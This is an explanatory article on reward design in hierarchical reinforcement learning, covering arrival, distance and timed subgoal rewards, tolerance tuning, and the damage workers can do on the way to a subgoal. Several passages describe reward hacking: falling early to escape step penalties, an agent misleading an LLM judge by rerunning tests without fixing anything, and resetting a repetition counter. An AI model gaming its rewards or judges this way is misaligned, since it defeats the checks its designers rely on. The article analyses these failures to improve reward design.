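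Levy and colleagues use the arrival reward in Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). The worker receives 0 for arriving and −1 for every other step, and it has at most H actions to reach each subgoal.

An untrained worker rarely reaches its subgoal by chance, so HAC uses hindsight goals to let it learn from misses. Suppose the worker starts at (0, 0), the subgoal is (3, 4), H is 5 and the worker ends up at (3, 2). Each of the five steps earns −1. The system then stores a second copy of the attempt with (3, 2) as the subgoal, in which the last step earns 0. This copy is a correct example of how to reach (3, 2). Because the worker's network takes the subgoal as an input, some of what it learns about reaching (3, 2) can carry over to nearby subgoals.

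The copies contain only places the worker has reached. If every attempt ends on the near side of a wall, no copy shows how to get to the far side. This may be why hindsight goals helped so little in Trott and colleagues' maze.

In Levy and colleagues' experiments, HAC did better on three simulated robot tasks than HIRO, which uses a distance reward. That is encouraging for the arrival reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect, because HIRO also lacks hindsight goals and trains its manager differently.

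### What the arrival reward fixes, and what it doesn't

Under the arrival reward, waiting at the wall in the earlier grid example earns −1 per step, the same as standing anywhere else outside the tolerance. If H is 20, waiting earns −20 and the 12-step detour earns −11. The detour is better whenever H is at least 12, whereas under the distance reward H must be at least 20.

If H is 10, waiting and setting out both earn −10, so the worker has no reason to prefer either. An estimate that included rewards after the tenth step could still favour the detour. But Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, note that the original HAC keeps its estimates between −H and 0. With γ = 0.99, the detour is worth about −10.5 and waiting forever −100, so a lower limit of −10 would make both estimates −10. Gürtler and colleagues removed the limit in their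 version of HAC.

The incentive to end the episode early remains if each step that falls short of the subgoal earns −1 and arrival earns 0. A worker that walks five unit steps to its subgoal then earns −4. If it falls on the first step and the fall ends the episode, it earns only −1, provided that the learning method counts everything afterwards as 0. Falling therefore earns more whenever the subgoal is at least three steps away. A reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise removes this incentive, because a worker that falls earns nothing. Gürtler and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in the manager, which could otherwise have ended its own penalties early by immediately setting an impossible subgoal.

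The arrival reward also leaves the subgoal gap unchanged. In *MGHRL*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2019) describe a HAC-style system that controls a simulated robot arm. The worker receives the arrival reward for moving the arm's gripper to a position chosen by the manager, and they state that success at the task does not affect the worker's reward.

In one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, the gripper has to hit a puck so that it slides across a table and stops at a target. The gripper's speed matters a great deal, but a subgoal that contains only a position can't specify it. The system succeeded in 36% of sliding tasks, compared with 76% of pushing tasks and 92% of tasks where it had to pick up a box and move it. The missing speed may explain part of the difference, but sliding a puck is also hard for other reasons, and the three comparison methods succeeded in only 5% to 23% of sliding tasks.

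### How close counts as arriving?

Since the worker receives a reward of −1 for each step outside the tolerance, its best route is the shortest one to the edge of the tolerance, and it earns nothing more by going further. If the subgoal is five units away and each step covers one unit, the worker needs five steps with a tolerance of half a unit but only three with a tolerance of two units. Stopping short probably does no harm when the subgoal is a waypoint in an open room, but when it is a button that opens a door, the worker can earn the maximum reward without pressing the button.

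A wide tolerance can also bring back the problem with walls, because systems usually measure the distance to the subgoal in a straight line. Suppose the tolerance in the grid example is 2.5 units. The worker at the wall is two units from its subgoal, so it already counts as having arrived. It can stand still for one step and earn 0, the highest possible reward. The manager then has to choose another subgoal while the worker is still on the wrong side of the wall.

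Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit-Implicit Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Tasks with Sparse Reward*, report failures that may have this cause. In their system, a planner acts as the manager and proposes positions for the blocks that a robot arm must move. The worker receives the arrival reward, with a small tolerance. The planner chooses a new subgoal when the worker arrives or reaches its time limit (30 steps in the block tasks).

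Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on each of two simulated tasks, stacking three blocks and pushing four blocks to their targets. They sorted the failures by the distance between the subgoal and the position of the blocks at the end of the episode. Failures were far more common at distances below 0.1 and above 1.0 than in between. The researchers suggest that the distant subgoals were still too hard for the worker, and that the closest ones differed so little from the current state that the worker counted them as achieved too soon.

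If a subgoal is very close to the final goal, the algorithm uses the final goal instead. It does not check for subgoals very close to the current state. After a premature arrival, the planner therefore has to choose another subgoal from almost the same position, and it may choose almost the same one.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Wang and colleagues counted failures at each distance, but not how many successful episodes ended at the same distances, so the counts don't show how risky a close subgoal is. They also measured the distances at the end of the episode, so a worker that properly reached its last subgoal would appear in the lowest range too, even if the task failed because the subgoal was a poor one. To tell these cases apart, they would have needed the distance when the planner set each subgoal.

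### Changing the tolerance during training

A narrower tolerance makes premature arrival less likely, but an untrained worker may then never arrive. Each additional feature in the subgoal makes arrival harder. In HAC, the worker has to be within tolerance on every feature separately. If it were within tolerance 90% of the time on each of ten independent features, it would be within tolerance on all ten only about 35% of the time.

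Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice matters. They took the tolerances that earlier researchers had tuned for HAC and multiplied them by factors from a quarter to four. They used four simulated tasks:

- In Drawbridge, a ship has to pass a bridge as soon as it opens.
- In Platforms, the agent has to use two moving platforms to reach a higher level.
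- In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright.
- In UR5Reacher, a robot arm has to move to a given position.

These are HAC's average success rates near the end of training:

| Task | ¼ of usual tolerance | ½ | Usual | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawbridge | 97.5% | 60.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Platforms | 37.0% | 27.6% | 43.5% | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.3% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 77.1% | 64.9% |
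| UR5Reacher | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 90.1% |

A wide tolerance severely hurt performance in the two tasks that depend most on timing, and mattered much less in the other two. In Pendulum, the narrowest tolerance gave the worst results. Many of these averages come from runs that differed widely. In Platforms at the usual tolerance, for example, the standard deviation was 29 points.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues proposed setting the tolerance based on the worker's recent performance. Their method records how far the worker was from its subgoal at the end of each of the last 1,000 commands, then sets the tolerance for each feature to a chosen quantile of those distances. With a quantile of 0.1, a tenth of the recent attempts would have been close enough on that feature. As the worker gets more accurate, the distances shrink, and so does the tolerance.

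Whatever tolerance it started with, HAC succeeded in at least 88% of Drawbridge episodes with a quantile of 0.1 and at most 20% with a quantile of 0.5. The method replaces a tolerance for each feature with a single quantile, but the quantile still needs tuning because no value was best in every task. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' own table also shows that HAC succeeded 97.5% of the time with a fixed tolerance a quarter of the usual size, which contradicts their conclusion that HAC can't solve Drawbridge without their method.

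An adaptive tolerance also only requires the worker to do about as well as its better recent attempts. If its errors grow, the tolerance grows too, even though the task may demand a fixed level of precision. When Bortkiewicz and colleagues required the robot arm to finish four or ten times closer to its final target, both HAC and a later method they tested performed worse, and HAC's performance dropped more. Adapting the tolerance improved performance under these stricter requirements.

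### When a faster worker makes the task fail

The penalty of −1 per step encourages the worker to reach its subgoal as early as it can. In a maze where nothing else moves, that usually helps with the task. If the task depends on timing, the worker can become so fast at reaching subgoals that the manager's plan stops working.

Suppose a robot has to cross a bridge that opens at step 30, and touching the bridge while it is closed ends the attempt. Early in training, the worker needs 10 steps to reach each subgoal, so the manager learns that three subgoals bring the robot to the bridge just as it opens. With more training, the worker needs only 4 steps. Its return per subgoal rises from −9 to −3, but the robot now hits the closed bridge at step 12.

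The manager could use up time by adding subgoals that lead the robot aside and back. If the worker takes 4 steps to reach each subgoal, the manager needs eight subgoals to last until step 30. If the worker improves to 3 steps, the manager needs ten. The manager's latest plan stops working each time the worker gets faster, and systems like HAC also limit the number of subgoals per episode. If the limit is ten and the worker takes 2 steps per subgoal, the manager can fill only 20 steps with subgoals that the worker reaches.

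Gürtler and colleagues analysed this problem in 2021. HAC trains its manager on records that replace each subgoal the worker missed with the place it reached. This hides the worker's early mistakes about where to go, but not how long it took. The robot can start and end in the same places in two records, but the bridge may be closed at the end of one and open at the end of the other, depending on how fast the worker was at that stage of training.

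Including the bridge in the subgoal would not be a good solution, because the worker can't control the bridge and the manager would have to predict its movement exactly to set achievable subgoals. Gürtler and colleagues therefore restrict subgoals to the part of the state that the worker controls directly, such as its own position and speed. This restriction also creates the subgoal gap.

"Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals" introduces HiTS, a method in which the manager sets both the subgoal and the time of arrival. The paper compares HiTS with HAC and a single-level learner on three tasks built to test the problem.

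In the Platforms task, the agent has to set a platform moving at the right moment to be able to use it later. HAC levelled off at a success rate of about 40%, while HiTS reached about 86% and the single-level learner made no progress. Some HAC runs found a solution but lost it, usually quickly. Gürtler and colleagues tried giving HAC's manager more subgoals per episode, but success still levelled off at around 50%, so a shortage of subgoals can't be the whole explanation.

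In Drawbridge, the agent controls a sailing ship that can't brake. If it unfurls its sails too early, the ship hits the closed bridge and loses all its momentum, so the best policy is to wait before unfurling them. HAC could not reproduce this wait once its worker had become fast, and it ended with a lower return than the single-level learner, which unfurled the sails immediately. HiTS learned the correct timing. Gürtler and colleagues note that a HAC hierarchy can be recursively optimal here and still be far from the best policy for the task.

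In Tennis2D, a robot arm has to hit a ball so that it lands in a target area. HAC at first returned a small fraction of the balls successfully, but its success rate fell after about 1.5 million time steps. Gürtler and colleagues attribute the drop to the worker becoming too fast for a short series of subgoals to produce precisely timed movements. HiTS reached a success rate of about 40% within 20 million steps.

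The decline in Tennis2D most closely matches the made-up bridge example, because the hierarchy got worse at the task while its worker continued to train. The evidence would be stronger if Gürtler and colleagues had also plotted how long the worker took to reach its subgoals. Without that measurement, their explanation rests on the reward formula and on the success of a method designed to remove this problem.

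Speed may also explain why a narrow tolerance helped HAC so much in Drawbridge. A worker that misses its subgoal uses all H of its actions, and a narrower tolerance makes misses more common, which would give the manager a way to make the ship wait. Bortkiewicz and colleagues discuss their results in terms of precision and didn't test this possibility. If this explanation is right, the worker's return was lower in the runs where the task went well.

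### Setting a time as well as a place

In HiTS, the manager outputs a subgoal g and a number of steps Δt. The number counts down by 1 at every step, and the worker observes both the subgoal and the time left. Its reward for a step is

r = 1 if the worker is within tolerance of g when Δt reaches 0, and r = 0 otherwise

The command always lasts exactly Δt steps, and the worker's estimate doesn't continue beyond it. The worker earns nothing extra for arriving early, and it has to be at the subgoal when the command ends. In the bridge example, with three subgoals of 10 steps each, the robot still reaches the bridge at step 30 after the worker learns to cover the distance in 4 steps.

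This reward is even rarer than HAC's, because the worker has to be in the right place at the right time. HiTS therefore uses hindsight goals that include a time. If the worker was at (3, 2) five steps after some moment, the system stores a copy of that experience with the command changed to "be at (3, 2) in five steps."

Gürtler and colleagues proved that this removes the timing problem under certain conditions. The most important is that the worker's actions don't affect the rest of the environment. Elapsed time alone then determines how likely each position of the bridge is, however the worker moved. If the system also replaces missed subgoals with the places reached, the manager's records follow the same probabilities throughout training. The task reward also must not depend on the worker's state or actions between the arrival times.

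A tennis racket does affect the ball, but only at the moment of contact. Gürtler and colleagues expected the manager to learn to place an arrival time at that moment, so that the condition would hold before and after it. They found that the gap between the contact and the nearest arrival time shrank during training, and that the manager set more subgoals around the contact than in the rest of the episode.

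In another task, the agent had to catch a ball attached to a cup by a string. The cup can pull on the ball at any time, which violates the proof's condition, but HiTS still learned slightly faster than the single-level learner. HiTS can therefore work in some cases the proof doesn't cover, although one task is limited evidence of how widely this holds.

Gürtler and colleagues gave HAC subgoals that specified a place and a time, measured from the start of the episode, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. In Platforms, this version did worse than ordinary HAC. A worker that missed the time could no longer satisfy the subgoal, but it kept trying until it had used up its actions, which upset the timing of everything that followed. HiTS avoids this because its subgoals end on time whether or not the worker has arrived.

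HiTS still failed with most of the balls in Tennis2D, where its success rate was about 40%. Results in Platforms and Tennis2D varied widely between runs, and some Platforms runs temporarily lost most of their success. Gürtler and colleagues attribute this partly to the tasks, where a very small change in behaviour can turn success into failure. HiTS also requires the designer to know in advance which part of the state the worker controls.

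Setting a time doesn't remove the tolerance problem either. In tests by Bortkiewicz and colleagues, HiTS solved almost every Drawbridge episode at all five fixed tolerances, but its average success in Platforms fell from 85.7% at the usual tolerance to 14.3% at four times that size. Both averages have a standard deviation of 35.0 points. Seven runs would give exactly these figures if six were perfect and one failed completely at the usual tolerance, and one was perfect and six failed completely at the wider one, although the paper reports five runs for each setting. It seems that each run either learned Platforms or didn't, and that a wide tolerance made learning it much less likely.

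The timed reward also doesn't constrain the worker until the last step. Gürtler and colleagues gave the tennis robot the same command 100 times from the same position and recorded its joint angles. The angles varied more in the middle of the command and converged as the arrival time approached. Their training method encourages this variation by adding a bonus for random behaviour wherever randomness doesn't reduce the reward. If nothing between the start and the subgoal matters, the variation is harmless and helps the worker explore.

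### Subgoals judged by rules and language models

For a language-model agent, a subgoal may be a sentence such as "find the first toilet paper", which can't be checked by measuring a distance against a tolerance. In the web agents that *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) examines, a language model judges from the agent's recent actions and the resulting page whether the subgoal is complete. The agent then moves on, tries again or makes a new plan. If the model wrongly judges the subgoal complete, the agent moves on before the work is done, as it can when a tolerance is too wide.

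Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, train a single language model to set subgoals, act on them and decide when each is complete. The model earns 10 if it completes the whole task, and this reward counts towards every step. It earns nothing for declaring a subgoal complete. The other rewards are penalties of 0.1, which fixed rules assign in four cases:

- The subgoal names no object or place that exists in the environment.
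- The task succeeds, but a subgoal along the way ended with an error message such as "Nothing happens".
- The same action produces the same observation for the third time under one subgoal.
- The output lacks the required format.

Diao and colleagues chose penalties for clear mistakes partly to reduce the risk that the model would exploit the rewards. Unlike HAC, their method gives the model no reward for arrival, and each step's reward also depends on the result of the task.

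They tested the system on text-based household tasks and science experiments, with two sizes of model. The table shows success rates with all the rewards and with the task reward alone:

| Test environment | Smaller model, all rewards | Smaller model, task reward only | Larger model, all rewards | Larger model, task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 96.1% | 90.3% | 99.2% | 91.4% |
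| VirtualHome (household) | 63.3% | 57.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| ScienceWorld (science) | 64.8% | 57.0% | 71.5% | 69.2% |

The penalties helped in all six comparisons, by 2 to 8 points. This shows that they are useful for training, but it doesn't rule out the model sometimes exploiting them. For instance, the rule against repetition applies only within a single subgoal, so a model could declare the subgoal complete, set a similar one and restart the count. Diao and colleagues don't report this happening, and the task reward discourages it if the wasted steps make the model fail.

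In one reported example, a model judged too early that it could move on to its next subgoal. The task was to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. The model had been trained without the step in which it reviews its progress. It dealt with the first roll, then set the subgoal of putting the second in the toilet before it had found a second roll. The action had no effect, and the task failed. Leaving out the review step lowered the success rate in ALFWorld from 96.1% to 87.8% for the smaller model and from 99.2% to 93.8% for the larger one. These figures include every effect of the review, so they don't show how often the model moved on too early.

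Rewarding an agent when a judge approves its work brings back the reward gap in a new form. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a language model to judge some of its intermediate rewards, including one for repeatedly attempting a fix and retesting. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The system adds exact checks for repeated commands and commands that do nothing. As in HIPIF, these checks can only lower the reward, so the agent can't raise its reward by satisfying them. *Lean4AgenticRL* claims the checks largely prevent the most common tricks.

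Workers in text environments can also satisfy subgoals without serving the task. *SCOPE* (2025), which uses a language model as a one-time teacher for a manager and a worker, traces many of the worker's failures to the items it was carrying when a subgoal began. While pursuing earlier subgoals, the worker had picked up irrelevant items or far more of some resource than it needed, and its training hadn't prepared it to continue from there. A version without a manager to adjust the plan after such failures completed only 24% of its tasks.

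## What damage can a worker do on the way to a subgoal?

A worker can reach its subgoal on time and still ruin the task on the way. This is one form of the subgoal gap. If the goal space contains only positions, then breaking an object, touching a hazard or arriving out of control doesn't reduce the worker's reward unless it causes a delay. A well-trained worker will do any of these if it gets there sooner that way. Some of the damage is over by the time the worker arrives, but some lasts and can make the rest of the task impossible.

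### A bomb on the straight route

In HIRO's Ant Gather task, Nachum and colleagues scatter apples, worth 1 each, and bombs, worth −1 each, in random places.

In this made-up layout, the worker is on a grid at (0, 0), its subgoal is an apple at (5, 0), and a bomb lies at (3, 0). The straight route takes five steps and crosses the bomb. The shortest safe route takes seven, because the worker has to step aside and back. Without discounting, the two routes earn:

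| Reward | Over the bomb | Round the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival reward | −4 | −6 |
| Distance reward | −10 | −14.8 |
| Progress reward | 5 | 5 |
| HiTS's timed reward, with the time set to 7 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 |

The arrival and distance rewards favour the route with the bomb, and the other two worker rewards leave the choice of route to chance. The robot's observations in Ant Gather include depth readings of its surroundings, so a worker might be able to detect the bomb, but none of these rewards gives it a reason to avoid the bomb.

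Adding the task reward to the worker's reward, as some systems do, doesn't necessarily help. With equal weights, the arrival reward and the task reward add up to −4 on the route over the bomb and −5 on the route around it. The worker takes the safe route only if the task reward's weight is above 2, or above 4.8 with the distance reward. A longer detour would need a larger weight.

The total score can also hide this damage, because each apple cancels out a bomb. HIRO's average of 3.02 could come from about three apples and no bombs, or from about eight apples and five bombs.

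### Damage that can't be undone

In Ant Push, the robot starts at (0, 0) and the target is straight ahead at (0, 19), but a movable block at (0, 8) stands in between. Nachum and colleagues describe what the robot has to do:

1. It moves to the left, around the block.
2. It pushes the block to the right, which clears the way.
3. It walks to the target.

A greedy robot walks forward and pushes a block ahead of it until the block fills the passage to the target. Fixed blocks keep the robot from reaching the far side to push it back. The block is eight units long, so the robot has to stop about seven units from the target, but it must get within five to succeed.

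Suppose the manager sets (0, 8) as the subgoal. The worker can walk eight units straight ahead, or about 24 units round the left side. Both routes end in the same position, and the straight one earns more under both the distance and the arrival reward. But on the straight route the worker pushes the block into the passage, while on the longer one it pushes the block aside. A subgoal that contains only the robot's position doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

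In Ant Fall, the robot stands on a platform four units high, and a chasm eight units wide separates it from the target. The robot has to walk to the right, push a block into the chasm and cross on top of it.

Including a feature in the goal space doesn't ensure that it affects the worker's reward enough to prevent damage. HIRO's goal space includes the robot's height, so falling into the chasm does affect the reward. But suppose the subgoal is at (0, 21), one unit beyond the chasm. A worker at the near edge is nine units away. If it drops into the chasm and walks to the far wall, it is one unit short and four units too low, a distance of about 4.1. The distance reward is therefore higher at the bottom of the chasm, even though the robot can't cross from there.

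These examples describe the environments and the reward formulas, not measured worker behaviour. Nachum and colleagues don't report what went wrong in the episodes that HIRO failed. The task reward in both environments is the negative distance to the target, so a greedy manager or a learner without a hierarchy could make the same mistakes.

### Arriving too fast or off balance

In HIRO, the robot observes both its positions and its speeds, but the worker's reward uses only the positions. Other systems' rewards leave out more. In the grid tasks of *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced HRAC, the worker gets a reward of 1 when it is within half a unit of the subgoal in both x and y.

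Newer systems use similar rewards. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives its worker the arrival reward, based on features such as the robot's position on a map. The worker follows a series of waypoints, switching to the next as soon as it reaches the current one. If the features contain only position, reaching a waypoint at high speed counts the same as reaching it under control.

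An arrival reward can even favour the run. In this made-up example, a vehicle starts at rest six units from its subgoal and can change its speed by one unit per step:

| | Distance covered in each step | Arrival reward | Distance needed to stop afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast arrival | 1, 2, 3 | −2 | 3 units |
| Controlled arrival | 1, 2, 2, 1 | −3 | 0 units |

If a wall stands two units beyond the subgoal, the fast vehicle hits it after the worker has collected its reward and the command has ended. The sailing ship in Drawbridge, which can't brake, is an extreme case of the same problem.

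If the distance reward continues after arrival, it discourages the fast approach, because the vehicle overshoots and moves away from its subgoal. Without the wall, the fast vehicle would earn −13 over five steps and the controlled one −9. So whether speed matters to the worker depends on both the goal space and when the command ends.

A robot's posture can matter throughout its movement towards a subgoal. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Free Locomotion of an Underactuated Biped* (2026), removing the posture terms shifted a two-legged robot's failures towards falls. The paper reports collisions separately but combines falls with timeouts, so its results don't show exactly how often the robot lost its balance. The full system succeeded in 98% of trials on maps without moving obstacles and 88% on maps with them.

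### A skull on the way to the key

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to fetch a key to open a door, and touching a rolling skull is fatal. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) describes h-DQN, a hierarchy trained on this game. The manager chooses an object on the screen, such as a ladder, the key or a door, and the worker tries to reach it.

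The worker earns 1 if it reaches the object and 0 otherwise. Kulkarni and colleagues calculate this from the relative positions of the player and the object, and they describe no penalty for losing a life. A worker that dies on the way loses its chance of that one reward, because a dead player can't reach the object, but it doesn't lose the points that the manager could have earned afterwards.

Suppose one route to the key is safe, and another is 11 steps shorter but kills the player 10% of the time. With h-DQN's discount factor of 0.99, the extra steps reduce the safe route's value to about 89.5% of what the short route would be worth without the risk. The risk reduces the short route's value to 90% of that same amount, so the worker takes the short route.

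The key is worth 100 points and the door another 300. If the player always opens the door after a safe arrival, the short route lowers the expected score from 400 to 360. Saving steps doesn't offset this loss in the manager's discounted return, because h-DQN discounts the manager's rewards once per subgoal, however many steps the worker takes.

Kulkarni and colleagues show a sample of play in which the manager chose the key and the worker collided with the skull on the way, which ended the episode. In later attempts in the same sample, the worker reached both the key and the door. The death is only one example, and the agent chose a tenth of its actions at random in that test, so it may have been an accident rather than a learned risk. They plotted how often the worker reached each object, but not how often it died on the way.

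They also suggested that subgoals could use relations other than reaching. In the game Asteroids, for example, the worker could earn a reward if its ship never touches an asteroid. They left such rewards to future work.

### Counting the damage separately

A high success rate can hide frequent collisions. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point behind two pillars. The arm could pass through the pillars, but it received a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one, on top of a small penalty for every step. The raw success rate stayed near 100% even for policies that collided in 80% of episodes. Hao therefore counted a *safe success* only when the arm reached its goal without touching a pillar.

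The arm had a single policy and no manager, but its situation resembles that of a worker with a position to reach and an obstacle in the way. It didn't observe the pillars, so it had to learn from its rewards where they usually stood. Hao trained it with pillars of 30 mm radius and tested it with larger ones. One version added a penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar:

| Reward | Closest approach in training layout | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
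|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 and proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

A collision penalty is the same at every distance outside the pillar, so the highest-reward safe route passes just beside it. Multiplying the penalty by up to 50 produced a reliable margin in only a few runs. A worker penalized for touching bombs would probably learn to pass just beside them too, and any small error could then set one off.

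The proximity penalty made the arm's path about 19% longer. At the end of training, the arm reached 93.5% of its goals with the penalty, compared with 99.0% without it. The arm kept a fixed margin from the pillars because it couldn't observe how large they were.

The most direct evidence about workers comes from *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026). They tested three hierarchies based on HRAC in mazes with a four-legged robot. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to a wall. All three hierarchies use the distance reward. One ignores the cost, one penalises it in the manager's training, and the third, ITES, addresses it at both levels.

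ITES trains a network to predict which states are unsafe. The manager uses these predictions to choose safer subgoals, and the worker uses them to check its movements. During training, a learned simulator predicts where the worker's actions will lead during the current command, and the worker's objective penalises actions that lead to unsafe states.

In a C-shaped maze, the three hierarchies had similar success rates, between 89% and 93%, but Gorbov and colleagues report that ITES reduced cost violations by 42%. When they removed the worker's safety term and kept the manager's, the cost varied more. They attribute this to workers breaking the safety limit on the way to safe subgoals, for example by accelerating too much.

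Gorbov and colleagues also claim that ITES stayed within its cost limit in every run, but their figures make this doubtful. In the C-shaped maze, its final cost was 15.2 ± 17.3, with a limit of 25. If 17.3 is the standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit, because five values between 0 and 25 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 13.

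A low cost isn't enough on its own either. CUP, a single-level method designed for safety, had an average cost of only 6.8 in the same maze, but the robot mostly stood still and never reached the target.

### Adding what the subgoal leaves out

The obvious fix is to add the missing features to the goal space. A manager in Ant Push could then specify where the block should end up, and the vehicle's manager could specify a low speed. The worker would have to meet these conditions to earn its full reward.

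The drawback is that the worker has many more subgoals to learn. With ten possible values for each feature, two features give 100 combinations and six give a million. Hwang and colleagues face this problem when their system searches for rarely visited places. With two or three features, it can divide the goal space into cells and count visits to each. For larger goal spaces, they use a more complex method based on a neural network's prediction errors.

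An experiment with HIRO also suggests that a wider range of subgoals can slow learning. Nachum and colleagues relabelled the worker's stored experience with random subgoals, so it practised many more of them. Training was faster at first but soon levelled off. They suspected that the worker had a harder problem because it had to learn to satisfy almost any subgoal, not just those the manager set. This evidence is indirect because they changed which subgoals the worker practised, not how many features each contained.

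Adding more features to the subgoal would not prevent every kind of damage either. A subgoal specifies the state on arrival, such as the block's final position or the vehicle's speed, and that state may not show that a bomb went off on the way. To rule out such explosions, the subgoal would need a feature that records the past, such as the number of bombs touched so far. Adding a penalty for each dangerous step to the worker's reward seems simpler, and it leaves the number of subgoals unchanged.

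Another option is to limit the worker's actions directly. In *OASIS* (2026), a learned manager sets subgoals for a mobile robot, but the lower level is a conventional controller that plans the robot's movements within safety constraints. The controller can't trade safety for a shorter route, as a worker can when danger is only a penalty in its reward. But the designer has to express the danger as a constraint the controller can apply.

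All these repairs require someone to identify what matters. Gorbov and colleagues note that a designer still has to choose the goal space for each task. ITES can learn which states are unsafe, but only from data that include such states. After 30,000 random steps in the C-shaped maze, its network recognised only 20% to 30% of unsafe states, and it needed about 500,000 training steps to become reasonably accurate.

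## Can the manager correct for what its worker does?

The manager learns from the task reward. If the worker satisfies a subgoal without helping with the task, the manager receives little reward for setting that subgoal and learns to set a different one. A badly designed worker reward may therefore do no lasting harm, as long as the manager can find subgoals that lead the worker to help with the task.

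HIRO shows that a manager can correct for what its worker does. The worker's distance reward does not depend on walls or movable blocks, yet when Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO in 2018, the robot solved both Ant Maze and Ant Push in over 90% of episodes.

### Leading the same worker round the wall

In the earlier grid example, the worker stands at (−1, 0) and waits at the wall because its subgoal, (1, 0), lies just behind it. Suppose that each command lasts five steps and that the manager earns 1 if the robot gets to (1, 0). The manager can set three subgoals instead of one:

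| Subgoal | Worker's route | Distance reward for walking | Distance reward for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 5) | Five steps north | −10 | −25 |
| (1, 5) | Two steps east, then three steps of waiting | −1 | −10 |
| (1, 0) | Five steps south | −10 | −25 |

Every move now reduces the worker's straight-line distance to its current subgoal, so it never has to accept a lower reward first. The worker reaches the target after 15 steps. This sequence of subgoals earns the manager 1, whereas setting (1, 0) three times in a row would have earned it nothing.

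The manager still has to discover the sequence. If only the target gives a reward, every attempt earns 0 until one happens to succeed. A task reward based on straight-line distance can also trap the manager itself, as it did in Trott and colleagues' U-shaped maze.

A manager can even make use of a worker's fault. Suppose, as another made-up example, that a worker controls a robot that starts at (0, 0) and stops as soon as it is within two units of its subgoal. A button at (5, 0) works only if the robot stands on it. If the manager sets the subgoal to (5, 0), the robot stops at (3, 0) and nothing happens. If it sets (7, 0), the robot stops on the button. The manager can learn this without any information about the tolerance, because setting (7, 0) earns more task reward.

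A subgoal can be useful even if the worker doesn't reach it before the command ends. In Director, each command lasts eight steps, but Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often learned to choose the most distant goals the worker could achieve.

### What the correction depends on

The manager can only set subgoals that its goal space can express. Even if those subgoals are only positions, the manager can prevent some kinds of damage by choosing the worker's route. In the earlier example with a bomb at (3, 0) and an apple at (5, 0), the subgoals (0, 1), (5, 1) and (5, 0) lead the worker around the bomb. The manager must be able to observe the bomb and has to make three decisions instead of one.

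The manager cannot correct every fault by choosing a different subgoal. Suppose the worker drives a vehicle and is rewarded only for reaching the position the manager sets. If the tank fills automatically at a pump, the manager can set the pump's position as the subgoal. But if the worker has to take a separate step to refuel, it has no reason to do so, whatever position the manager chooses.

Commands also have to be short enough for the manager to intervene. With the three subgoals above, the robot needs 15 steps if commands last five steps, 25 if they last ten and 35 if they last fifteen, because it waits at each corner for the next command. The manager could save time by starting with (1, 5), which the worker can reach directly. But if one 15-step command lasts the whole episode, the manager can set only one subgoal, and if it chooses the target itself, the worker ends up at the wall.

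Srivastava and Jerath tested a four-legged robot in a maze, with the manager issuing a command every 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. The robot finished fastest on average with commands every 10 steps. Learning was comparable at 20 steps and became unstable at 50 or more. Commands every 5 steps did worse than every 10, which they attribute to the manager not making full use of what the worker could do in one command. Their system gave the manager an extra reward, so the best interval may differ in other systems.

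Finally, the worker's behaviour has to stay stable long enough for the manager to learn from it. If a designer narrows the tolerance in the button example from two units to one, the worker becomes more accurate, but the manager's correction no longer works because the worker that receives (7, 0) now walks over the button and stops at (6, 0).

Training the worker first and then freezing it keeps its behavior stable and so easier to predict, but limits the manager to what the worker has already learned. Nachum and colleagues tested this with HIRO by training the worker on random subgoals for 2 million steps, then training the manager alone. This version did better than ordinary HIRO in Ant Gather, where the robot collects apples in an open space, but worse in the harder navigation tasks. Nachum and colleagues suggest that these tasks need different movements at different stages, which a worker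 can only learn if it continues training as the robot reaches new places.

### How training can hide the worker's faults

Many hierarchies train the manager on stored records so that it needs less new experience. Each record contains the starting state, the subgoal, the task reward collected while the worker pursued that subgoal, and the final state. These records go out of date as the worker learns, because the same subgoal would now lead to different movements.

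HIRO deals with this by relabelling. It keeps the recorded actions and looks for a subgoal that would make the current worker repeat them. It considers ten candidates:

- the original subgoal
- the change in state that actually took place
- eight random variations on that change

Each candidate g̃ receives a score:

score = −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

Here aᵢ is the recorded action at step i, and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would choose in the same state if it were pursuing the candidate subgoal. The candidate with the highest score replaces the original subgoal.

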